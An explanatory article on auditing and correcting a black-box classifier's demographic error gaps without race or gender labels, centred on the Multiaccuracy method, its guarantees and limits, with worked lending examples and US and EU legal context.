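# Correcting a black-box classifier's bias without race or gender labels: what can and cannot be achieved

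## What the auditor has and what is missing

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a category, for example by labeling a face as a woman's or predicting that an applicant will repay a loan. Many classifiers are right in most cases but make errors far more often for some demographic groups than for others. The developer can collect more data on the groups the classifier serves badly and retrain it. Researchers have also asked how much can be done by an outsider who can use the program but cannot see its internal workings and does not know the race or gender of the people it scores.

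A bank that rents a credit classifier from a vendor can submit applications and read the results as often as it likes. From its own files, it knows which of 4,000 past borrowers repaid and which defaulted, but it has no record of anyone's race or gender. A company that buys a face-analysis service is in much the same position if it has a few thousand photographs with correct answers but no record of who belongs to which group.

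In *Multiaccuracy*, Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) designed a correction method for this kind of client. They assume that the client can query the model and has an audit set, a fairly small sample with correct answers drawn from the population on which the model ought to work. Their auditor is a simple learning algorithm that searches the audit set for patterns in the model's mistakes. They assume nothing about how the vendor trained the model, and they want protection even against a vendor who built it to fail one group while looking fair overall. They see two obstacles to asking the vendor to retrain the model instead. Data on minority populations is often scarcer, and a company that sells predictions as a service may have too little incentive to do the work.

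In machine learning, "labelled data" usually means data with correct answers. A group label instead records which group a person belongs to. The bank has plenty of correct answers but no group labels.

### What an error gap looks like

In *Gender Shades*, the best-known demonstration, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, all three were right about 90% of the time on a popular benchmark. The programs were less accurate on women than on men, and on darker skin than on lighter skin. The two effects compounded, so accuracy was as much as 34 percentage points lower for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. These gaps were easy to miss because the usual test collections contained mostly lighter-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru found that they made up 79.6% of one facial-analysis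 benchmark, IJB-A, and 86.2% of another, Adience.

These figures describe products from 2018 and are no guide to what vendors sell now. Buolamwini and Gebru found the gap by sorting the faces by gender and by skin type, which they classified using a dermatologists' scale. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that they preferred skin type to race because racial categories shift with time and place and people within one category can look very different. Their method requires group labels, which the bank and the face-service client don't have.

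A few definitions are needed before going further. Most classifiers first produce a score between 0 and 1, such as an estimated chance of repayment, and then compare it with a threshold, often one half. A score above the threshold means "approve" and a score below it means "refuse". The error rate is the share of people for whom the resulting decision is wrong. Kim and colleagues write the error rate on a group S as

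er_S(f; y) = Pr[ f̄(x) ≠ y(x) ], for x drawn at random from S,

where f(x) is the score, f̄(x) is the score rounded to 0 or 1, and y(x) is the correct answer.

A lending model can make two kinds of error, which hurt different people. A false negative occurs when the model refuses someone who would have repaid, and a false positive occurs when it approves someone who goes on to default. The false negative rate is the share of repayers it refuses, and the false positive rate is the share of defaulters it approves. An error gap is the difference between two groups in either rate. The counts below are invented and include the group labels that the bank does not have.

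| | Repaid | Repaid, but refused by the model | Defaulted | Defaulted, but approved by the model | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (3,200 people) | 2,400 | 120 | 800 | 120 | 240 | 7.5% |
| Group B (800 people) | 500 | 130 | 300 | 30 | 160 | 20% |
| Everyone (4,000 people) | 2,900 | 250 | 1,100 | 150 | 400 | 10% |

The model is right 90% of the time overall. It is wrong for 240 of 3,200 people in group A (7.5%) and 160 of 800 in group B (20%), an error gap of 12.5 percentage points. The false negative rate, the share of people who would have repaid but are rejected, is 5% in group A (120 of 2,400) and 26% in group B (130 of 500), a gap of 21 points. The false positive rate, the share of people who would not have repaid but are accepted, is higher in group A, at 15% compared with 10% in group B. The model therefore underestimates how many people in group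 B would repay.

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) measures the same gaps using correct decisions instead of errors. Its true positive rate disparity compares the shares of repayers whom the model approves, here 95% against 74%. Its true negative rate disparity compares the shares of defaulters whom the model refuses, 85% against 90%. The gaps are again 21 and 5 points, with the signs reversed. The paper also defines demographic disparity, the difference in approval rates regardless of repayment, which here is 75% against 50%. Some of that difference arises because a smaller share of people in group B repaid, 62.5% against 75%. The other two measures exclude this effect by comparing repayers with repayers and defaulters with defaulters.

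An audit set needs enough people in each group. With 800 people in group B, the 20% error rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is tolerable. With 40 people it would be over 6 points, and a large gap between groups could be noise. Credit audits have a further problem, because a lender learns whether someone repays only after lending to them. An audit set of past borrowers therefore leaves out everyone the lender turned down, and error rates among those people may be different.

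Without group labels, the bank has only the bottom row of the table. The total would be 400 errors whether they were spread evenly, at 10% in each group, or concentrated as shown.

### Lowering a group's errors or equalising them

If the bank finds a way to correct the model, it could aim either to make fewer mistakes about group B or to make the two groups' error rates the same. These goals can conflict.

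In the invented example, a correction that cut group B's error rate from 20% to 12% and left group A's unchanged would serve both aims. Raising group A's error rate to 20% would close the gap without lowering either group's error rate. A correction that cut group A's error rate from 7.5% to 2.5% and group B's from 20% to 16% would improve the model for both groups but widen the gap from 12.5 to 13.5 points.

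Kim and colleagues aim to lower errors, and they contrast this with fairness definitions based on parity between groups. They also guarantee that if the original model already has a low error rate on a group the auditor can pick out, the correction cannot raise that rate by much. They call this guarantee "do no harm". Parity definitions don't provide it, because one way to satisfy them is to make the better-served group worse off.

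Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey. They use "Rawlsian fairness", after the philosopher John Rawls, for the aim of doing as well as possible by the worst-off group, and "group fairness" for the aim of reducing disparities. But their formula for the Rawlsian aim also measures disparity. It minimises the variance in average benefit across groups, so a model that was equally bad for everyone would satisfy it. A more direct measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group for which the model is least accurate. In the example it is 80%, and it rises only when that group's results improve.

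The choice of aim matters more when group labels are missing. Equalising two groups' error rates requires comparing the groups. A client can try to lower errors wherever they cluster without knowing who belongs to which group, but the clusters may not match the groups that matter.

### Two constraints, often confused

The bank cannot see inside the model and, as a separate limitation, does not know anyone's group. Black-box access lets an auditor submit inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor read and change the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the internal representation it computes from each input.

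| | With group labels | Without group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | Can measure the gap and adjust outputs group by group | Can search for patterns in the errors and adjust outputs to match |
| White-box access | Can measure the gap and retrain with the groups in view | Can retrain, without knowing who is in which group |

All four combinations of model access and group labels occur. A bank that builds its own credit-card model has white-box access but, in the United States, usually lacks race labels. A college may know its students' demographics but not control the model behind its student warning system, because a vendor runs it. The client in Kim and colleagues' setting has neither white-box access nor group labels. When a method that uses both outperforms one that has neither, either the access or the labels may explain the advantage.

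The phrase "without group labels" also needs care, because labels can be used at several stages. One is fitting the correction, when an algorithm learns which predictions to change. Another is choosing its settings, such as how many rounds of correction to run or how complex a pattern the auditor may look for. Kim and colleagues warn that with too expressive an auditor or too many rounds, the correction starts to fit noise in a small audit set. Stopping when overall accuracy peaks can give a different result from stopping when worst-group accuracy peaks, which requires group labels to detect.

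A method that doesn't use group labels in fitting may still need them later to check the result. Kim and colleagues report that their correction improved accuracy for minority groups even though the algorithm never received minority status as a feature. They could measure this because they had group labels for the people in their experiments. A bank without such labels could run the same correction on its own borrowers, but it would have no direct way to confirm that the correction had worked for the people it was meant to help. More generally, Wang and colleagues point out that the standard group-fairness measures need complete demographic information in both training and evaluation.

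### Why the labels are missing

In American lending, these labels are missing mainly for a legal reason. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex (*§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*). However, lenders must collect some of this information for home loans and certain small-business loans. They may also ask for it to test their own compliance, if they tell applicants that answering is optional and that the law forbids using the answer against them, and if they meet the regulation's other conditions for self-tests. For credit cards, car loans and student loans, lenders ordinarily do not have the labels, as Kallus and colleagues describe. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*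 (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) describes the same general bar and the use of proxies, which are predictions of race from data such as surname and address, in place of the missing labels.

The rules around this bar changed in 2026. On 22 April the CFPB issued a final rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and declared that the Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability. This is liability for a neutral-looking policy that falls more heavily on one group and has no legitimate business justification. The rule took effect on 21 July. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the agency adopted it as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. A second rule, issued on 1 May, narrowed the collection of small-business lending data. It excluded agricultural loans and merchant cash advances, and it removed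 the reasons for denials and the finer racial and ethnic categories from the data collected. The compliance date is 1 January 2028.

The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* does not list the bar on asking about race among its changes. A lender is therefore no freer than before to record the data it would need to find an error gap, and it now has less federal reason to look for one.

It is unclear how long this will last. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development association sued over the April changes on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs. This was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Some states are keeping or adding protections. Fourteen state attorneys general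 issued guidance in September affirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and elsewhere (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A lender with that worry might well prefer a correction that never uses race, though it is unclear how a court would treat one.

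In health care the obstacle is more often practical. Kallus and colleagues write that health plans and providers lack race and ethnicity data on most of their enrollees and patients because collecting it is expensive and because people hesitate to give it for fear of discrimination. The survey by Wang and colleagues also describes people who leave their gender off health questionnaires and job applicants who withhold it in fields dominated by the other gender. Such refusals are unlikely to be random. If the people who most expect bad treatment are the ones who decline to answer, the available labels will under-represent them, and an error gap computed from those labels could be too large or too small.

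Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places extra restrictions on "special categories" of data, including racial or ethnic origin, religious belief, health and sexual orientation. Gender is not on the list, so in Europe these restrictions affect race labels much more than gender labels, whereas the American rule covers both.

The EU's AI Act contains an exception for finding and correcting bias. It was originally in Article 10(5), the subject of van Bekkum (2024), *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, and covered only providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a. The exception now also covers deployers, the organisations that use a system, and AI systems and models outside the high-risk class. According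 to the preamble, harmful bias can arise from what deployers do as well as from what providers do, for example with risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences. A client who rents a classifier can now rely on the exception directly, but the extension does not oblige them to test for bias.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* sets strict conditions on whoever uses the data. They must limit its re-use, secure it, control and document access, record why they needed it, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. As the text reads, a client who lawfully gathers race labels for an audit therefore cannot pass them to the vendor who could retrain the model, nor can a vendor who holds such labels pass them to the client. Ordinary commercial arrangements often have the same effect, since a contract for scores need not include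 the demographic records behind them.

The remaining condition requires anyone relying on Article 4a to show that they could not detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. If a correction that uses no group labels works well enough, the legal case for collecting the labels weakens, and a client who wants them will have to explain where that correction falls short.

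## Finding systematic errors without group labels

The bank has a score and a known outcome (1 for repaid, 0 for defaulted) for each of its 4,000 past borrowers, so it can compute each borrower's residual, which is the model's score minus the outcome. With a score of 0.3, a borrower who repaid has a residual of −0.7 and one who defaulted has a residual of 0.3. A single residual means little, because even a good model is sometimes wrong. But if the residuals of many similar borrowers average well below zero, the model is scoring that kind of borrower too low.

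Kim and colleagues base their approach on the observation that if a model's mistakes concentrate in one group, and the group's members differ from other people in the recorded features, then those features will help predict the residual. A simple learning algorithm can pick up this pattern even if no one has identified the group. The approach fails when the features contain no information about group membership.

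### How a test exposes a hidden bias

Suppose the bank's model scores group B 0.24 too low on average and group A 0.06 too high. With 800 people in B and 3,200 in A, the biases cancel, so the average residual over all borrowers is zero. Suppose also that 1,000 borrowers have a thin credit file, meaning few past loans or cards, and 600 of them belong to group B. The bank can see everything in this invented table except the two group columns.

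| | People | In group A | In group B | Average score | Share who repaid | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin file | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 0.53 | 0.65 | −0.12 |
| Other borrowers | 3,000 | 2,800 | 200 | 0.79 | 0.75 | +0.04 |
| Everyone | 4,000 | 3,200 | 800 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0 |

Among borrowers with thin files, the average residual is −0.12. Sampling noise in an average over 1,000 people would be roughly 0.013, so a residual this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is only half the true bias against group B, because the average also includes 400 borrowers from group A. If thin files were equally common in both groups, the two biases would cancel here too, and the bank would detect neither.

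In this example someone had to think of checking thin files, but the auditor automates the search. It receives the features and residual of each person in the audit set and fits a function h(x) that predicts the residual from the features. The client then multiplies h(x) by each person's residual, ideally using people whose data was not used to fit h, and takes the average. If the average exceeds a chosen tolerance, the model fails the audit. The function h shows where the model's scores are too high or too low, and it is later used to correct them.

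### The definition of multiaccuracy

The condition behind this check, multiaccuracy, comes from *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), which introduces it as a step toward the stronger condition of multicalibration. The paper calls a model "accurate in expectation" on a group if its average score there is close to the average true probability, and multiaccuracy requires this for every group in a chosen collection. The paper credits its algorithm for achieving this to a 2009 complexity theory paper by Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, which studied when a limited class of tests can distinguish a complicated function from a simple stand-in. According to *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026), a model is multiaccurate exactly when no test in the class can distinguish its scores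 from the real outcomes.

Kim and colleagues' version replaces groups with tests. A test c assigns every input x a number between −1 and 1, and C is the class of tests under consideration. The model f is (C, α)-multiaccurate if, for every c in C,

E[c(x) · (f(x) − y(x))] ≤ α,

where E is the average over the whole population and α is the tolerance. The simplest test equals 1 for members of some subgroup and 0 for everyone else. Because the inequality only limits the average from above, C also needs the negative of each such test, to catch scores that are too low. The version that Kim and colleagues published in 2019 puts an absolute value around the average, which has the same effect.

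In the bank's example, c equals 1 for thin files and 0 otherwise. A quarter of borrowers have a thin file, so the average is 0.25 × (−0.12) = −0.03, and the negative of the test gives +0.03. The model fails if α is 0.01 and passes if α is 0.05.

Multiplying by 0.25 makes the condition more lenient for small groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues average the error within each group, so the same tolerance applies to large and small groups. Under the population-wide average, a tolerance α of 0.01 allows an average error of 0.2 in a group that makes up 5% of the population. A client who cares about small groups therefore has to set α far below the bias it would accept.

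The groups covered by C may overlap, and nobody has to list them in advance. Kim and colleagues give the example of all combinations of four features, which would cover people of a particular race and gender who also share two other characteristics. If race and gender are not among the features, the class covers only the groups that can be identified from the remaining features.

### Why the auditor cannot test everything

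If C contained every possible test, it would cover every group, but one of those tests would equal 1 wherever the model's score is too high and −1 wherever it is too low. A model could pass that test for a small α only if its scores almost exactly matched the correct answers for nearly everyone. Kim and colleagues point out that this would mean learning the correct answers exactly, which is impossible from a small sample. *SURE* (Chakrabarti, 2023), which presents a method for retraining classifiers without group labels, describes the same problem in terms of error rates. If every subset of people counts as a group, the worst-served group is the set of all the people the model got wrong.

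Someone who looks at the outcomes may find a set of people who did better than the model predicted. The model may have overlooked something about them, or they may have been lucky, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe the difficulty as telling these two cases apart. They hold the model responsible only for sets that someone could have identified efficiently from the available data. A set defined by a few recorded characteristics qualifies, but a random list of names does not, because the only way to describe it is to list every name.

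A larger class also takes more data to audit. For a finite class, the required sample grows with the logarithm of the number of tests, divided by α². With 50 yes-or-no features, there are about 3.7 million ways to choose four of them and specify an answer to each. The logarithm of that number is about 15, so with α at 0.1 the formula gives roughly 1,500 people, ignoring constant factors, which is a sample the bank could plausibly audit. If the class instead contains every subset of 4,000 borrowers, it has 2 to the power of 4,000 tests. The logarithm is then about 2,770, and the formula gives 277,000 people, more than the bank could plausibly audit.

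### Linear and tree auditors

Kim and colleagues used two learning algorithms as auditors. Ridge regression predicts the residual as a weighted sum of the features, with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. A regression tree sorts people into sets using a sequence of yes-or-no questions and predicts the average residual in each set. They limited the tree to five questions per person, which allows at most 32 sets.

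Decision trees and ridge regression detect different patterns. If a lending model underestimates only young borrowers with little credit history, a tree can isolate them with two splits. Ridge regression would assign part of the error to all young borrowers and part to everyone with little credit history, unless someone added the combination as a feature. But a five-level tree can use at most 31 splits, while ridge regression can add up weak signals from hundreds of features. Kim and colleagues used trees for income and disease records and ridge regression for faces, which fits these strengths, but they did not compare the two on the same data.

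Their ridge auditor for faces also predicted a different target, 1/(1 − f(x) − y(x)), which is the rate at which a standard measure of prediction error changes with the score. For someone whose correct answer is 1, this is −2.5 at a score of 0.4 and −10 at a score of 0.1, while the residual only moves from −0.6 to −0.9. Confident mistakes therefore count for much more. That helps when a model is confidently wrong about a whole group, but it also gives more influence to examples whose recorded answer is wrong. To limit the effect of outliers, they smoothed the target where its absolute value exceeded 10.

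Chakrabarti compared two shapes in simulations. His method looks for boxes, regions defined by a range of values on each of a few features, much like the sets a tree produces. An earlier method separates the model's mistakes from its correct answers with a linear boundary. In the simulations, small subgroups of 200 people each sat inside a noisy majority of 2,500 and followed a different pattern. The linear method did best when there were two subgroups placed so that one line could separate both from the majority. With four subgroups, no single line could do this, and the linear method often did worse than the boxes.

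Chakrabarti's subgroups were compact clusters, which boxes fit well, and both methods retrained the classifier, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about auditors that work from outside the classifier. His tests on real data are also less informative for a client without group labels, because the algorithms' inputs included race, gender and, in one dataset, age, although these were not marked as sensitive. On a dataset about reoffending, the boxes used features such as "age under 25" and "sex is female". This is a good test of searching for a group among many recorded features, but finding a group that the data do not record is much harder.

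His precaution against noise would transfer more directly. The method accepts a region only if the difference between the region's share of the model's mistakes and its share of the model's correct answers exceeds two standard errors. The bank could apply a similar check before acting on a pattern its auditor found. The bank would still need some caution, because if the auditor examines thousands of patterns, a few will pass by chance.

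A model can also pass an audit without being multiaccurate. A tree-fitting algorithm usually chooses one question at a time, so it can miss a pattern that only shows up when two questions are combined. A five-level tree that the algorithm didn't find might still reveal a bias.

### From average bias to error rates

A group's average residual can be zero even when the model's decisions about its members are wrong. For example, suppose 50 of 100 borrowers repay and 50 default, and a model gives every repayer a repayment score of 0 and every defaulter a score of 1. The residuals average to zero, but all 100 decisions are wrong. A test that uses only group membership would not detect these errors.

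Kim and colleagues' Proposition 1 gives a condition under which multiaccuracy does limit errors. It needs a test that tracks the correct answers inside the group. Let S be a group that makes up at least a share γ of the population. Define an ideal test for S that equals 1 for members whose correct answer is 0, −1 for members whose correct answer is 1, and 0 for everyone outside S. Let τ be the average distance, over the whole population, between this ideal test and the closest test in C. If the model is (C, α)-multiaccurate, then

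er_S(f; y) ≤ 2(α + τ)/γ.

The proof uses the fact that, for anyone in S, the residual times the ideal test equals the residual's absolute value. Multiaccuracy limits the average product of the residual and the closest test in C to α. Residuals are at most 1 in absolute value, so replacing that test with the ideal one raises the average by at most τ. The absolute residuals in S, averaged over the whole population, therefore come to at most α + τ. Every wrong decision involves an absolute residual of at least one half, so wrong decisions about members of S affect at most a fraction 2(α + τ) of the population. Dividing by γ gives an error rate within S of at most 2(α + τ)/γ.

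For a group that is 5% of the population, a guarantee of at most 10% error requires 2(α + τ)/0.05 ≤ 0.10, so α + τ can be at most 0.0025. Suppose that α is zero and that the closest test outputs 1 or −1 inside the group and 0 outside. Each wrong answer then adds 2 to the distance, so the test can be wrong about at most 2.5% of the group. The proposition therefore guarantees that the model is right for 90% of the group only if C contains a simple rule that is right for at least 97.5% of it. The client does not need to know the rule or the group it works for, but few real groups will have such a rule.

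Lending is a particularly hard case. Kim and colleagues treat the correct answer as a fixed function of the input, which is reasonable for a photograph, but two identical loan applications can have different outcomes. If everyone in the group looks the same on paper and 80% repay, even the best possible test is wrong about 20% of them. In that case τ is 0.02, and the proposition guarantees only that the error rate is no higher than 80%.

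Measuring α is difficult too. With 4,000 borrowers, a test on a 5% group involves about 200 people. If the size of their residuals is typically around 0.4, sampling noise in the population-wide average is about 0.0014, more than half the allowance of 0.0025. The bound is easier to meet for larger groups. For a group that makes up 20% of the population, α + τ can be as high as 0.01. Kim and colleagues suggest that audit data could deliberately over-represent people who have suffered discrimination, which would raise γ. A face-service client could do this by collecting more varied photographs, but the bank has no group labels to identify which past borrowers to add.

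The weakness comes from multiaccuracy itself, not just from a loose proof. Casacuberta and colleagues proved that in some cases a test in C has a correlation of one half with the correct answers, yet no adjustment of a multiaccurate model's scores correlates with them at all. For a yes-or-no test, a correlation of one half means being right 75% of the time. They rank multiaccuracy lowest of three related conditions, and its main advantage is that it takes little computation to achieve. Proposition 1 explains why richer classes of tests give more protection, but evidence that the method lowers error rates in practice has to come from experiments.

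### Which features to give the auditor

An auditor for face images needs each photograph as a manageable list of numbers, called features. Kim and colleagues produced these lists with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a short list and then rebuild the image from it. Training one requires no gender labels. The researchers compared these features with those from the classifier's last and second-to-last layers, and concluded that the autoencoder features worked best.

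This is plausibly because a network trained to tell men from women can discard whatever it does not use for that task, while an autoencoder has to keep skin tone, hair, clothing and lighting to rebuild the picture. The classifier's errors may depend on those features. Kim and colleagues connect the result to an older argument in the fairness literature that detecting unfairness requires awareness of the characteristics involved.

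One of the figures behind the conclusion cannot be right, however. On LFW+a, a collection of face photographs with race and gender labels, the 2018 paper gives these results for the correction with autoencoder features:

| | Share of faces | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 21.0% | 11.3% |
| Men | 79.0% | 3.2% |
| Black | 4.9% | 6.0% |
| Not Black | 95.1% | 4.9% |
| Everyone, as printed | 100% | 4.1% |

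The printed overall error rate of 4.1% cannot be right, because every face in the test is either Black or not Black and the error rate is at least 4.9% in both groups. Weighting the rates for women and men by their shares of the faces gives 4.9%, and weighting by race gives just under 5%. The same calculation by gender reproduces the printed totals for the original model and both retrained models, which suggests that the mistake is in the 4.1% figure. The paper's table also seems to swap two population shares, because it puts Black men at 18.8% of the faces although Black people of both sexes make up only 4.9%.

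The 2019 version does not resolve the question because it reports face results only for PPB, Buolamwini and Gebru's smaller, more balanced collection, and omits the LFW+a results and the comparison of representations. Kim and colleagues have released code and a file of LFW+a attributes, so someone with the photographs could rerun the experiment.

If the true figure is 4.9%, the correction with autoencoder features made about 55 more mistakes on the 6,880 test faces than the printed 4.1% implies. Retraining the classifier's last layer, which had an overall error of 4.5%, would then beat it. Overall error on this dataset therefore doesn't establish that autoencoder features are best. The error rate for women still fell from 23.1% to 11.3%, which shows that the auditor found a real pattern of errors. That is evidence that these features are useful, but not that they beat the alternatives.

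The ranking is less useful to a client with black-box access, which cannot read the classifier's internal layers and so cannot use two of the three options. The client can choose only among representations it can compute itself, and the comparison included just one of those.

### Auditing as diagnosis

An audit can be useful even if nobody corrects the model. A developer may know that a classifier makes too many mistakes without knowing whom they affect, and collecting more training data at random may not help the people affected. In the 2019 paper, Kim and colleagues suggest ranking inputs by the size of h(x), the auditor's prediction, and looking at the extremes.

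The researchers tried this on the PPB test photographs. In the first round, the three highest-ranked faces were all women, some Black and some white. The lowest-ranked were men in suits, so the researchers suspected that the classifier treated a suit as strong evidence that someone was a man. After one step of correction, they ran the auditor again, and it concentrated on dark-skinned women. This matches the labelled data, in which the original model misclassified 39.8% of dark-skinned women and 5.2% of lighter-skinned women.

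The display covers only a handful of photographs, and people had to recognise gender and skin tone by eye to interpret it. The bank couldn't do this, because its highest-ranked cases would be loan files. It might learn that the model underestimates people with thin credit histories, but not whether most of those people belong to a particular racial group.

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) shows a way to narrow this gap. It examined a risk-profiling algorithm at DUO, the agency that runs student finance in the Netherlands, using a tool that groups similar people into clusters and looks for the cluster with the most bias. This technique differs from predicting residuals but has the same aim. The clustering did not use data on students' migration background. The cluster it flagged contained more students in vocational education, more who lived close to their parents,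 and more aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50.

The researchers then compared this profile with aggregate statistics on students' migration background. The cluster matched the groups those statistics had shown to be at a disadvantage, students with a non-European background. This comparison required only totals, so no individual student needed a group label. But the researchers present it as a check on the clustering method, not as a replacement for an audit that uses group data.

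## Correcting the predictions from outside the model

Kim and colleagues' method, Multiaccuracy Boost, uses the auditor's predictions to correct the model's scores. The client audits the scores, adjusts them, and repeats the process until the auditor finds nothing large enough to act on. The client applies these corrections to the scores the model produces, so the vendor's model doesn't change. According to the R Project, Multiaccuracy Boost is the default method in mcboost, a package for the statistics language R.

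### The steps of the algorithm

1. The client sorts inputs into two parts by their original score, with scores of one half or less in one part and higher scores in the other. For the bank, these are the people the model refuses and the people it approves. This split never changes.
2. The auditor fits a function h to the residuals three times: for everyone, for the refused and for the approved.
3. For each of the three, the client multiplies h(x) by the residual, takes the average, and picks the largest result.
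4. If the largest average is no more than the tolerance α, the client stops and keeps the current scores.
5. Otherwise, the client changes the score of everyone in the chosen part, making it proportional to exp(−ηh(x)) times the old score, where η is a step size. It then returns to step 2 with the new scores.

The split matters because errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the bank's model scores the thin-file borrowers it refuses 0.12 too low, and scores an equal number that it approves 0.12 too high. Their average residual is zero, so an auditor that examines everyone together, without the score as a feature, may find nothing. It would find both errors if it examined the refused and approved borrowers separately. Kim and colleagues add that a model's false positives and false negatives may have different causes, each simple enough for the auditor to detect on its own.

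To score a new applicant, the bank queries the vendor's model, checks whether the score is above or below one half, and applies the stored adjustments in order. The bank needs the applicant's features and the vendor's score, but no group label.

### One update worked through

In their proof, Kim and colleagues multiply the odds, f/(1 − f), and then convert the result back to a score. Suppose an applicant has a score of 0.40, η is 1 and h is −1, which means the score is far too low. The multiplier is exp(1), about 2.72. The odds are 0.40/0.60, or 0.67, and multiplying them by 2.72 gives 1.81. The new score is 1.81/2.81, or 0.64, which moves the applicant from refusal to approval. Multiplying the score itself by 2.72 would give 1.09, which is not a valid score.

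An h of −1 is extreme. The residual for a score of 0.40 is never below −0.6, so an auditor that predicts residuals accurately would not return −1 here. In the bank's example it would return −0.12 for thin files, and the same applicant's score would rise only from 0.40 to 0.43. If every thin-file borrower had the average score of 0.53, one round would raise it to 0.56. Because the steps get smaller as the residual shrinks, five rounds would raise it only to 0.62, still short of the 65% who repaid.

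The client also has to choose α to suit the auditor. In the bank's example, the yes-or-no test for thin files gave an average of 0.03. A regression auditor returns −0.12 for thin files and 0.04 for other borrowers, so its average is 0.25 × 0.0144 + 0.75 × 0.0016, or about 0.005. With α at 0.01, the procedure would make a correction if it used the yes-or-no test, but with the regression auditor it would stop at once and leave the bias in place.

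Each round subtracts ηh(x) from the score's log-odds, so the whole correction is a sum of small adjustments. A score of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, so no finite adjustment can move it. The method therefore needs a vendor that returns graded scores. If the vendor returns only "approve" or "refuse", the client would first have to replace those answers with numbers strictly between 0 and 1, such as 0.1 and 0.9.

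### How many rounds and how much data

Kim and colleagues measure progress by the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Raising a repayer's predicted probability of repayment from 0.40 to 0.64 lowers that person's loss from 0.92 to 0.44. The same change for a defaulter raises the loss from 0.51 to 1.03. The update lowers the total loss if enough of the people whose predictions it raises are repayers.

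The analysis assumes that the client can estimate each average to within α/4 and updates only when the estimate is at least 3α/4. The true average is then at least α/2, and the loss falls by at least η(α/2 − η). With η set to α/4, the loss falls by at least α²/16 in every round. Since the loss cannot go below zero, the process has to end.

Theorem 2 states the result. Let ℓ(f₀) be the original model's loss, d a measure of how rich the class of tests is, and δ the acceptable chance of failure. The algorithm reaches multiaccuracy within

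T = O(ℓ(f₀)/α²) rounds,

using about T · (d + log(1/δ))/α² examples, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

With an original loss of 0.5 and α at 0.1, the proof allows up to 800 rounds. Auditing all combinations of four features out of 50 took roughly 1,500 people at this tolerance, so 800 rounds with new people each time would take 1.2 million, far more than the bank's 4,000.

Kim and colleagues took much larger steps than the theorem covers. In their income experiment they set η to 1, which makes η(α/2 − η) negative, so the proof guarantees nothing. There is still good reason to expect large steps to work when the auditor is a regression tree. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) notes that the curvature of this loss on the log-odds scale is at most 1/4. One update therefore lowers the average loss by at least η times the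 average of h × residual, minus η²/8 times the average of h². A regression tree predicts the average residual in each of its sets, so those two averages are equal on the data used to fit it. With η at 1, the average loss on that data falls by at least seven eighths of their common value.

For faces, the auditor predicted the rate of change of the loss instead of the residual. Kim and colleagues prove that the number of rounds then grows with log(1/α) instead of 1/α², provided the auditor can predict the rate of change closely. The algorithm stops when the auditor cannot do so. The face corrections finished in five and seven rounds, while the income correction took 50.

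Kim and colleagues write in the abstract of the 2019 version that the method improves overall accuracy at each step. Their proof is about the loss, which can fall while the number of wrong decisions rises. For example, an update might raise ten defaulters' scores from 0.49 to 0.51, so that the model now wrongly approves them, while also raising the scores of a hundred repayers who all remain below 0.5.

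### Fresh data and overfitting

The theorem assumes a new sample for each round. Suppose the bank's sample happens to include a few young borrowers with little credit history who repaid by luck. The auditor finds the pattern, and the client raises the scores of everyone like them. If the client then audits the same 4,000 people, the residuals for this group are close to zero and the model passes, even if the pattern was due to chance. Auditing new people would show whether it was real.

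Few clients have enough data to use a separate batch in each round. The income experiment had 3,017 people in its audit set and ran for 50 rounds. Separate batches would have held about 60 people each, or about two for every set in a tree with 32 sets, so the run very probably reused its data. Fifty such trees can contain up to 1,600 adjustments, which is a lot to fit to 3,017 people. Kim and colleagues suggest that clients with little data pool it in one batch and add random noise, which limits how closely later rounds can fit that particular sample.

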